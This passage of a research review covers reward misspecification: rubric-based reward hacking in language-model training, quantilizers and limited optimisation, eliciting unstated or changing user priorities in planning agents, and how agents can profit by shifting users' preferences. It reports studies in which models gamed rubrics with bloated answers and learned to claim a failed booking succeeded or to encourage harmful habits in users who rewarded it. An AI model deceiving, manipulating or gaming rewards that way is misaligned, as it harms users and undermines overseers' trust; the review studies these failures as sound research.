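| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups, reworded and with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Optimising the ordinary sum of the criteria raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and the full method recovered 10.8. The group scores are still added together, so the model can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

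The untrained model isn't better in every respect, because its cautious answers omit most of the items on the checklists. But the checklists contained useful information. Fine-tuning the model on example answers from the same collection, without any reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, though its score on a graduate-level science test fell from 41.1 to 36.0. The effect of the ordinary sum also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in a comparison on medical prompts and by 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing.

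Another remedy is to vary the checklist during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't rewarded every time. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that wasn't used in training. In their standard medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science.

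Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without it. The peaks were about the same, so dropout mainly protects developers who train for too long. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the checklist unchanged. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the checklists before training begins.

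### Stopping short of the maximum

If the problem comes from pushing a proxy too far, a less aggressive optimiser may be enough. A robot that stops at five hurried chores gives the user the full 25 without needing a better measure of what the user wants. Skalse and colleagues name limited optimisation as one of the main ways to prevent reward hacking.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions and picks at random from the fraction with the highest proxy scores, instead of always taking the top-scoring action. If the base distribution is one to six chores, all equally likely, choosing from the top half means doing four, five or six. The average value is then 24.3, compared with 19.8 for the base distribution. But if the base distribution runs from one to twelve, the top half averages only 1.8, compared with 10.8 for the base distribution. A quantilizer's safety therefore depends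 on its base distribution, which should consist mostly of behaviour that people already find acceptable.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove results on both sides of this question. They study agents that know their environment well and maximise a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. One of their examples is a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, but this would make a catastrophic blackout more likely.

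They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The bound is very large if each outcome is unlikely to be attainable, because the proxy then has to rank a huge number of alternatives correctly. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. An extended version assumes this only for outcomes in different groups. The bound is much smaller for a short list of chores, because the robot can always leave everything undone. That outcome is certain to be attainable, so the multiplier in the bound is only 1.

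Another theorem by Marklund and colleagues, which they call Goldilocks' law, supports limited optimisation. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy, optimised to a suitable level, does better than the best policy chosen without any information, provided a mild condition holds. The theorem doesn't show how to find that level, and they point out that limiting optimisation also limits the good an agent can do.

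Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, such a penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning. Stopping training when true quality peaks is better, but in Yang and colleagues' runs the training score did not show when that happened, and the judge that could detect it cost 20 times as much to use.

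Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that takes less compute. They sampled the model's answers with the checklist in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to give the same answers without it. This gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run.

Holding back can also help the household robot in its original hour, when it doesn't need to hurry. If it picks at random from the four schedules that waste no time, the user gets an average of (13 + 12 + 12 + 5) / 4 = 10.5 on a dry day, more than twice the 5 from a robot that maximises the number of goals. This is still 2.5 less than the best schedule gives, but the robot could choose that schedule reliably only if it knew that the user prefers a laid table and sorted post to a vacuumed floor.

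## Why users cannot state all their priorities in advance

The household user could have told the robot beforehand that a laid table and sorted post matter more than a vacuumed floor. Users leave out priorities like this for at least four reasons.

Users may think something is too obvious to say, such as that dinner should be cooked in a clean pan. They may misjudge what the agent will do. The household user might not bother to say "start with dinner", because any person would start there. They may be unable to put a number on a priority. A user may know that dinner matters most but not whether it is worth two vacuumed floors or five. They may also not have seen the options yet. Until somebody works out which chores fit into an hour, the user has no reason to compare a vacuumed floor with a laid table and sorted post.

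### What contracts leave out

Economists and lawyers have long studied the similar problem of how to write a contract that gets one person to act in another's interest. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that such contracts are routinely impossible to write, and argues that it is just as impossible to specify an AI agent's reward that completely. A farmer's contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may look complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

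Most of the reasons for gaps in contracts have a counterpart in the design of rewards.

| Gaps in contracts | Gaps in an agent's reward |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every situation | The designer overlooks side effects |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Design and engineering are costly |
| Nobody can describe a condition clearly or prove that it holds | No known technique can teach the agent the right reward |
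| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designer plans to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer expects a third party to fill the gap |

Some of these gaps are deliberate. If both parties will know more next year, it can be a mistake to settle everything today.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also cite an example of an incomplete proxy from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. A school that pays teachers by their students' test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't measure, so a fixed salary may be better.

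Human contracts mostly work despite their gaps. Suppose somebody pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it. Custom and law add implied terms to the contract, so a worker who broke the vase could lose money, the job or a good reputation, and would probably feel guilty. A robot with the same reward per box would ignore the vase.

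The comparison is imperfect because human agents have interests of their own, so a contract has to give them a reason to serve somebody else's. A robot has only the goal its designer gives it, so in principle the robot and designer have no conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that a conflict appears whenever the reward differs from what the designer wanted, because the robot then pursues the reward.

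The other difference is that a robot lacks the social norms and pressures that fill the gaps in a human contract, such as fear of dismissal or embarrassment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building robots that predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful and count that judgement against the action. They think writing the norms into the robot beforehand is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on context. For example, if the boxes contain urgent supplies for trauma patients, breaking the vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe it will anger the gods.

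A robot that could predict such judgements would spare the vase and probably use a clean pan. But no community has a view on whether this user would rather have the post sorted or the floor vacuumed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat learning a community's norms as a separate research programme from learning one person's preferences. Implied terms can therefore cover what nearly everybody would think too obvious to say, but not the priorities that differ between users.

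### When the user expects a different plan

Users choose their instructions partly by imagining what the agent will do with them. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) bases its account of misspecified rewards on this idea. A user starts with expectations, such as which situations the agent should reach or avoid, and picks a reward that would meet those expectations if the agent and its surroundings were as the user believes. The reward is misspecified if, in the agent's actual surroundings, at least one policy that maximises it breaks an expectation.

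In the simplest example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe place and the other to an unsafe place, and the agent can't act after reaching either. Suppose the user has confused the two switches. If the agent's reward depends on which switch it presses, the user will reward the wrong one. Rewarding the other switch would get the agent to safety, but the user would reject that reward as a mistake. No single reward can both look right to the user and produce the outcome the user wants.

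The example depends on rewarding the action. A reward for reaching the safe place would work despite the user's confusion, because it describes the outcome and leaves the choice of switch to the agent. Mechergui and Sreedharan likewise conclude that the agent should try to infer the user's expectations, which still apply even when the user is wrong about how the world works.

If users listed their expectations instead of choosing a reward, the list might be very long, and they might leave out anything they think impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore have the agent work backwards from the reward. The agent calculates which situations every optimal policy would reach in the world as the user pictures it, and which situations none would reach. The first set includes everything the user wants reached, and the second everything they want avoided.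 The agent then looks for a policy in its own world that reaches every situation in the first set and none in the second. If there isn't one, it asks the user about individual situations.

In simulated grid worlds of 81 to 144 squares, the agent needed about 2 to 14 questions on average, depending on the type of world. However, the experimenters gave the agent the user's mistaken picture of the world, and a program answered the agent's questions. A household robot would first have to find out what its user believes.

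*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same idea to goals. A user asks a robot for a cup of tea, and the nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The user also describes how to make the tea, which involves climbing a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can still learn from the plan. If the plan had worked, the user would have had tea made with good leaves and the robot would have used a ladder, so the user's full goal must be some part of that result. The robot can ask whether the ladder matters, learn that it doesn't, and get the good leaves another way.

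Users leave things out when they can't imagine the task going any other way. Nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water, so a general question like "Is tea all you need?" won't help. A question about one particular fact, such as "Would you mind if I didn't use water?", is easy to answer. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected without asking anything. Making tea took 4.2 questions on average, which is a lot for such a simple task.

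*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, studies goals that users don't mention because they assume any plan will achieve them. For example, a tourist who doesn't know about the metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, and looks forward to seeing both. The agent knows about the metro and sends the tourist that way, so the tourist reaches the museum without having seen the city.

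A bottleneck is a situation that every route to the goal passes through. The river and the centre are bottlenecks in the tourist's picture of the city but not in the agent's. Tulli and colleagues have the agent consider a range of pictures the user might have, find the bottlenecks in each, and treat them as possible implicit subgoals. If the agent can pass through all of them on the way to the goal, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks first about those it can't reach at all. They prove that this order minimises the expected number of questions. In mazes with 64 positions, the agent asked an average of 3.2 questions this way, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every bottleneck.

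They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked about everything and one that asked a single targeted question. Overall, 68.5 per cent said they would rather buy the one that asked a single question. The preference was clear in a tour guide scenario, where the other robot asked 22 questions. In an office scenario, where the other robot asked only five, 17 of 26 people preferred the single-question robot, too few to rule out chance.

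### Putting a number on a goal

Users may know which goals matter most and still give misleading numbers. Lieder, Chen and colleagues built an assistant that recommended which of a user's goals to work on first (*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, 2022). Users named the most important thing they wanted to get done in their lives, and the assistant gave it a value of 100 per cent. Users then valued their other goals as percentages of that one and estimated how many hours everything would take. The assistant recommended the goal whose next milestone earned the most points per hour.

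In an experiment with 259 people, participants rated the goals the assistant recommended as less useful and less interesting than goals picked at random from their lists. The assistant tended to recommend small goals that users could finish quickly. Lieder and colleagues suspect that users understated how much more their biggest goals were worth, and that a scale from 1 to 100 per cent made this worse. Users probably also underestimated how long some of the small goals would take. The researchers didn't ask participants why they disliked the suggestions, so these explanations are unconfirmed.

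The same mistake would leave the household user without dinner. If dinner is worth 100 points, the table, the watering and the vacuuming are each worth 20 on a dry day, and the post is worth 10. Suppose the user gets the order right but writes 60 for each of the first three and 40 for the post. Dinner, the table and the post then total 200, while the four small chores total 220, so the robot does the small chores instead of cooking.

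### Plans that the request rules out

A traveller asks a planning agent for restaurants rated at least 3.8. The traveller would happily accept slightly lower-rated restaurants that cost less than half as much, but how much lower depends on what is available, which the traveller hasn't seen yet. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and tests whether agents can correct such requests before they start planning.

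Planning agents usually turn a request into a specification, a set of written conditions, and search only among plans that meet all of them. The next table compares three trips, using invented figures, to show why just changing the cutoff doesn't help.

| Trip | Average rating | Average meal | Would the traveller accept it? | Rating at least 3.8 | Rating at least 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.1 | $50 | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
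| B | 3.4 | $20 | Yes | Ruled out | Allowed |
| C | 3.4 | $50 | No | Ruled out | Allowed |

The strict cutoff rules out trip B, and the loose one lets in trip C. Adding a price limit of $30 to the loose cutoff would get rid of C, but also of A. The specification needs an exception, which Zhang and colleagues write in the form

cᵢ ∨ (cᵢ⁻ ∧ cⱼ),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Here cᵢ is the original condition (a rating of at least 3.8), cᵢ⁻ is a weaker version of it (at least 3.3), and cⱼ is what the traveller gets in return (meals that average under $30). This allows A and B and rules out C.

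To measure how well agents find such exceptions, Zhang and colleagues needed to know which plans a user would accept. They therefore simulated users with hidden preferences. Each user cares about six features, such as meal cost or hotel rating, with low, medium or high importance. A program scores a plan by how far each feature exceeds or falls short of what the user expects, weights the results by importance, and subtracts a penalty for going over budget. If U is this score and p₀ is the best plan that meets the original request, the user accepts plan p when

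U(p) ≥ U(p₀) − 0.05,

provided p also meets one condition that the user won't give up for anything.

The agent sees none of this. It has ten units of feedback, and each question it asks the user or plan it shows them uses one. A language model puts the user's reactions into words without revealing any numbers. The agent can look through the available options without using any units. It then submits a revised specification, and a separate planner, which has no contact with the user, searches for a plan that meets it.

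Zhang and colleagues built 88 travel and 87 shopping tasks from existing benchmarks. Each contains a trade-off that the user would accept but didn't mention. They kept a task only if the trade-off allowed a clearly better plan and no simpler change to the request worked as well. The results therefore show how much a revision helps when such a trade-off exists, not how often one exists in real requests.

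The next table gives the percentage of tasks in which the planner delivered a plan the user would accept. In each pair, the first figure is for a planner based on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and the second is for one based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

| Specification | Travel | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fixed facts, such as dates and destination | 8 / 11 | 9 / 11 |
| Original request | 12 / 14 | 26 / 22 |
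| Original request with the trade-off added | 55 / 47 | 38 / 57 |
| Agents' revisions (lowest to highest) | 10–47 / 10–47 | 26–47 / 24–41 |

Adding one correct trade-off to the travel requests raised the Gemini planner's success rate from 12 to 55 per cent. Ignoring the user's conditions altogether gave even worse results than following them exactly, because almost all possible plans are bad.

A request can rule out nearly every plan the user would accept, as happened with a trip for two from Newark to Savannah. Of about 7.4 million possible plans, the user would have accepted 51,915. The request limited restaurants to an average of two cuisines, which hardly mattered to this user, and omitted the price of meals, which mattered most. Only 20 plans met the request, seven of them acceptable, and the planner found none of the 20. Allowing up to six cuisines if meals were cheap raised the number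 of matching plans to 2,680, of which 81 per cent were acceptable, and the planner delivered one of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 existing agent systems on the travel tasks and eight on the shopping tasks. They measured the share of acceptable plans that each revised specification allowed, giving more weight to plans the user would like more. The best agent's travel revisions allowed 32 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the reference specification, which had the correct trade-off. In shopping, the figures were 13 and 53 per cent. Most of the travel agents' revisions excluded unacceptable plans nearly as well as the reference did, so the agents' main failing was that they still excluded too many acceptable ones.

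### Asking about preferences or showing plans

The travel agents spent about three quarters of their actions asking questions or checking plans by themselves, and only a tenth showing plans to the user. The systems that showed more plans outside the request also recovered more plans that the user would accept, but this could be because better models do both. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave a single model four sets of instructions, then repeated the test with a second model. The middle columns of the table show the results for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with plans again weighted by how strongly the user feels about them.

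| Instructions to the agent | Acceptable plans allowed (%) | Allowed plans that are acceptable (%) | Planner succeeds, Gemini 3.6 Flash (%) | Planner succeeds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 10 | 15 | 22 | 14 |
| Check plans without the user | 23 | 7 | 19 | 19 |
| Show single plans outside the request | 44 | 14 | 35 | 39 |
| Show pairs of plans to test a trade-off | 29 | 15 | 26 | 32 |

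Both ways of showing plans worked better than asking, with either model. On the trip to Savannah, the agent that asked questions used all ten and learned, for example, that the user preferred "a lower variety of cuisines", but it left the specification unchanged. The agent that showed single plans offered one whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, and the user accepted it. After ten plans, this agent had relaxed the limits on cuisines and cost enough to allow 47,420 plans, 41 per cent of them acceptable.

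But the agent could ask only which direction the user preferred on one feature, or whether that feature mattered. It could not ask, "Would you accept lower-rated restaurants if they were much cheaper?", and the simulated user never gave exact cutoffs. The experiment therefore shows only that reactions to plans are more useful than answers to simple questions about single features. A good question about a trade-off might work as well as a plan, at least for users who can answer it without seeing examples.

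Showing plans also did no better than letting the same model work as it liked. Gemini 3.6 Flash led the planner to an acceptable plan in 31 to 36 per cent of the travel tasks without special instructions, depending on the software around it, and in 35 per cent when it showed single plans. Agents that showed single plans tended to loosen one limit after another, which let in bad plans along with good ones. Agents that tested trade-offs with pairs of plans were more selective when they found a trade-off between features the user cared about, but Gemini found one in only 28 of 88 tasks.

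All these results depend on the simulated users behaving like people. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 students to judge six travel scenarios each. The students read a description of a traveller and chose between a plan that met the traveller's request and one that didn't. They chose the plan outside the request 70 per cent of the time when it offered the trade-off that the simulated user would accept, but only 18 per cent of the time when it offered something the traveller didn't care about. Most choices matched the simulated user's in 11 of the 12 versions of the scenarios, and choices were evenly split in the other.

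That reasonably supports the way the simulation turns preferences into decisions. But the students were working from someone else's written preferences, so the study doesn't show that travellers discover their own trade-offs in the same way.

The simulated users also have fixed preferences and judge every plan consistently, whereas real users may form their preferences only as they see results, as *DiscoverLLM* (2026) assumes. Each task contains a single planted trade-off between two features of the same kind of option, such as the price and rating of restaurants. Real trips can involve several trade-offs at once, including between different kinds of options, as when a traveller might choose a cheaper hotel to afford a better flight. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold in such cases.

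### Why not write longer instructions?

Users can add priorities that their requests leave out, but the language models tested in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) met a smaller share of requirements when given many at once. The study used 60 requirements for three jobs, including giving travel advice. Models met 98.7 per cent of requirements when given one at a time, but GPT-4o met only 85.0 per cent when the instructions contained 19. Some requirements conflicted, but others were missed for no obvious reason. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models can probably follow much longer lists.

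Language models also fill some gaps in instructions, which makes long instructions less necessary. In the same experiments, models reliably met 41.1 per cent of requirements that the instructions didn't mention. The rate was highest for format requirements, at 70.7 per cent, and lowest for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about the weather, at 22.9 per cent. The household user's wish to have the garden watered only on dry days also applies only in certain circumstances. Relying on models to fill gaps is risky too, because a new version may fill them differently.

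Even a model that followed instructions of any length perfectly would depend on the user to know what to write. The tourist would have to ask for a route across the river while believing that every route crosses it. Adding conditions can even make the result worse, because each one can only reduce the number of plans that meet the request, and the travel requests in ReSHAPE already ruled out nearly everything the user would have accepted. To allow more plans, the traveller has to write exceptions, and writing useful ones requires knowing roughly how much money a lower rating would save.

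Longer instructions work for priorities that users know but haven't written down. "Always cook dinner" would be enough for the household robot that counts goals. After cooking, it would use the remaining 20 minutes to lay the table and sort the post, because that achieves the most goals in the time left, and this would be the best schedule. The user would probably think to add that instruction after one evening without dinner.

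## Priorities that change while the agent works

A user who states every priority correctly may still want something different half an hour later. How the robot should respond depends on what has changed.

### Rain, candles and a takeaway

Sometimes the facts change but the user's priorities don't. Suppose the household robot has 35 minutes, which is too little time to make dinner, so it plans to water the garden and vacuum. On a dry day, this plan is worth 4. If it starts to rain, the plan is worth only 2, and the robot should vacuum and sort the post instead, for 3. The user only ever wanted the garden watered on dry days, so a fixed utility function can handle this if it takes the weather as an input.

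A user can also discover a preference when they learn about an option. While fetching plates, the robot mentions that there are candles in the cupboard. The user hadn't thought about candles and now wants them on the table. A utility function with no entry for candles gives the table the same score with or without them. The designer could add candles to the function, but can't list everything a user might notice and like.

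The user may also change their mind. Twenty minutes into the robot's usual hour, with dinner half cooked, the user decides to order a takeaway. A cooked dinner is now worth nothing, but a laid table is still worth 2 because the user will eat the takeaway at it. In the remaining 40 minutes, the robot can lay the table, vacuum and sort the post, for a total of 5. If it finishes cooking first, it has time only for the table and the post, which are worth 3. The original utility function still gives 13 for finishing dinner and doing those two chores, so a robot that maximises it keeps cooking.

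Making the user's current wish another input, like the weather, doesn't solve the problem if the robot can change the wish. If cooking is worth 10 when the user wants a cooked dinner and nothing otherwise, the robot scores 5 by accepting the takeaway and 13 by talking the user out of it. If the designer also gives a takeaway 10 points whenever the user wants one, accepting it scores 15, which beats 13. But if the robot talks the user into a takeaway at the start of the hour, it has time for all four small chores and scores 17 on a dry day, so it now gains by arguing for takeaways every evening.

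*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that adding a person's state of mind to the inputs doesn't settle which state of mind to judge by.

### Preferences that surface during a task

*ACCORD* (2026) tests language-model agents on preferences that the user reveals or forms during the task, whereas ReSHAPE uses fixed preferences. A second language model plays the user in 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. The table shows how well agents satisfied each of the four kinds of preference in the tasks they completed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair of figures gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 first and GPT-5.1 second.

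| Preference | What the simulated user does | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | Reveals it if the agent asks | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.88 / 0.68 |
| Flexible | Admits to being flexible if the agent reports difficulty | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| Unachievable | Accepts a fallback if the agent reports that the first choice is unavailable | 0.82 / 0.71 | 0.61 / 0.49 |
| Triggered | Forms it only if the agent mentions the feature | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.49 |

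The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet one. Triggered preferences, which resemble the candles, were by far the hardest in shopping. General questions don't uncover them, because the user has no answer until the agent brings up the right feature.

In travel, three of the five models did worse on unachievable preferences than on triggered ones, probably because of how the tasks are designed. Only one option for each booking satisfies everything, so an agent that chooses it for other reasons also satisfies the triggered preference by luck. Each unachievable preference comes with a decoy that meets all the user's other preferences but not the fallback, so an agent is much less likely to satisfy the fallback by luck.

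Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but it met every preference in at most 29.1 per cent of shopping tasks and 21 per cent of travel tasks with either of two prompting methods. One method asked the model for a short rationale before each action, and the other also made it declare whether it had any uncertainty to raise with the user. This declaration hardly changed Claude's results, but it led the weaker models to ask so many questions that they often ran out of turns. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, completed all of the travel tasks without the declaration but 57 per cent when it was required.

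The main score in *ACCORD* is the share of preferences met, with partial credit for flexible ones. Like the goal count, it can give the same score to a serious failure and a minor one. In one task, a user with gluten sensitivity wants a protein powder and has six preferences. A powder that contains gluten but meets the other five preferences scores 5/6, and so does one that is wrong only in the size of the tub.

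The models in these tests are also no longer the newest. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

### Requests revised halfway

None of the four kinds of preference in *ACCORD* is a plain change of mind like the takeaway. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 181 web tasks in which the user revises the request during the task. Some revisions add a requirement, some replace one, and others replace one only under a condition, as when a traveller will accept an overnight flight if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each revision arrives once the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing its first search results.

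The most successful model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, met every requirement in 43.1 per cent of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 met a larger share of requirements on average than Qwen 3.8 Flash (68 per cent against 60), but Qwen met every requirement in more tasks (39 per cent against 37). Of these two, a user who needs every requirement met would therefore choose Qwen, even though a developer comparing average shares would choose Claude.

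Learning the requirements one at a time doesn't always hurt an agent's performance. In 30 tasks where the revisions only added requirements, the models did better than when they had the full request at the start in 32 per cent of comparisons, worse in 28 per cent, and the same in the rest.

Wishes the user has dropped seem to cause more trouble. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a simulated user replaces or withdraws wishes before the agent answers. When the user stated the final request all at once, eight models fully solved 58 to 64 per cent of tasks. After dialogues with many such changes, they fully solved 18 to 26 per cent.

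The drop comes mostly from the changes, not from the length of the dialogues. On the same tasks, the average score was 0.778 for a single request, 0.734 for a long dialogue without changes and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised one model's score from 0.367 to 0.467, and giving it a perfectly accurate list raised the score to 0.549. Even with that list, most of the loss remained while the old dialogue was still in view.

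An agent that starts again to avoid acting on outdated requests also throws away useful work. When *DynaRev* combined the original request and its revisions into one up-to-date instruction and let the agent carry on from the same web page, the share of requirements met rose from 0.647 to 0.718. With the same instruction but a fresh browser, the share was only 0.525. Likewise, if the user orders a takeaway after the household robot has laid the table, the robot should stop cooking but leave the table laid.

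Changed facts cause difficulties too, even though a fixed utility function can represent them. In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents' work partway through a task, then had the agents continue from that point twice, once undisturbed and once after a change. Most of the changes were to facts, such as a colleague editing the code or a tool working differently, and some were to the goal. All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 67 to 25 per cent.

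Part of that drop comes from extra checks on whether the agent preserved work that was still valid. In one case, an agent's code passed all 39 original tests, but the agent had deleted a feature that a colleague had just added. When the change affected a tool or session, no system succeeded both with and without it. An objective with the right inputs helps little if the agent keeps acting on out-of-date ones.

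Most of this evidence comes from simulated users and planned changes, but *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that real people supervising a web agent also changed their minds partway through tasks, and that the agent struggled to backtrack.

### Whose judgement counts

In the takeaway example, the later wish clearly counts. Hardly anyone would want the robot to keep cooking because of what the user said 20 minutes earlier. Carroll and colleagues describe a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

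If the assistant follows Alice's initial preferences, it refuses. She asked it to, and her instruction would have been pointless if she could cancel it whenever she felt hungry. But the assistant would also refuse if her doctor had since told her that her health was fine. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.

An assistant that follows people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one.

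If the assistant follows Alice's current preferences, it orders the food. This respects her right to run her own life but ignores an instruction she wrote for exactly this moment.

If Alice's final preferences count, the assistant has to predict how she will eventually judge its choice. People often judge better with hindsight, but Alice's later judgement will depend partly on what the assistant does in the meantime. The assistant can therefore get a more favourable judgement by influencing her.

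The remaining candidate is what Alice would want after thinking calmly about the relevant facts. This gives the most sensible answers, because it distinguishes between a craving after a bad day and a considered decision after good news from the doctor. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that whether an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences depends on what caused it. The AI has more reason to follow the change if the person's later choices reflect well-formed preferences than if the person stopped weighing all the information.

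It is hard to find out what Alice would want on reflection. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to guide users through reflective dialogues, on the view that people form preferences in new situations by reflecting rather than having them beforehand. If that is right, Alice's answer may depend on who guides the dialogue, and somebody has to decide what counts as good guidance.

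### When changing the user pays

A numerical version of Alice's case shows why an agent may gain from changing her preferences. Suppose she can be either worried or at ease about her health. The table gives invented scores for how Alice would judge one month of each policy in each state of mind.

| What the assistant does | Alice when worried | Alice when at ease |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her meals to her | 0 | 0 |
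| Refuses to order unhealthy food | 2 | −3 |
| Plays down the risks and orders fast food | −4 | 5 |

Alice starts out worried and stays worried unless the assistant plays down the risks, in which case she is at ease after the first month. The totals over a year are as follows.

| Whose judgement counts | Refusing | Playing down the risks |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | 12 × 2 = **24** | 12 × (−4) = −48 |
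| Alice in each month as it passes | 12 × 2 = 24 | −4 + 11 × 5 = **51** |
| Alice at the end | 12 × 2 = 24 | 12 × 5 = **60** |

An agent that maximises Alice's current or final approval will therefore play down the risks, even if it has no intention of manipulating her. Its score depends on her state of mind, which its actions can influence, so a good optimiser will use that influence.

If Alice judges each month as it passes, playing down the risks scores higher than refusing over n months when −4 + 5(n − 1) > 2n, which means n > 3, so the assistant gains from influencing her only if it plans more than three months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be reversed. If the average long-run score after the change is higher than the best available without it, an agent that maximises current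 approval will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Making the agent more short-sighted removes that incentive but can create others. A recommender system that optimises only for the next click may show clickbait, because its objective doesn't account for the later loss of users' trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including versions of the four candidates above. Each one either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows a policy only if the person would judge it at least as good as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In the example, when Alice is at ease, she objects to the assistant refusing, and when she is worried, she objects to it playing down the risks, so it can only leave her meals to her.

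### Replies and evidence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply that such a cautious rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. Schools and health campaigns, for instance, shape preferences deliberately. They would let an agent pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it changes that person. One limit restricts how much the person's short-term wants conflict with their longer-term values. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, restricts how dissatisfied the person is when looking back.

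However, they measure that dissatisfaction from the person's final state of mind. Playing down the risks would pass this test, because Alice is happy with the result once she is at ease. Other limits in their proposal, such as those on manipulation, would have to rule it out. Kanwal and Tran offer the framework as a starting point, and it still needs ways to measure these quantities and decide how much influence is too much.

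Experiments show that training can teach a model to influence users to get better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model to earn good ratings from simulated users. In some tasks, the user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give poor ratings if the model admitted this. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to discourage users from taking trips it couldn't book, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

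In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it for doing so, while treating other users normally. This happened even when only 2 per cent of users would reward it. Adding safety training did little to prevent this behaviour. The researchers chose situations in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice.

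Data from real users suggest that their immediate approval is an unreliable guide to what they want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs or lead them to judgements or actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of good ratings than average.

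Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted on the model's value judgements or used its scripts. Some sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and felt that the words weren't their own. A developer who trains on immediate ratings may therefore reward advice that users come to regret. Later ratings would reflect some of that regret, but training on them would also reward a model for changing how users look back on its advice.

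## Learning priorities from pairwise comparisons

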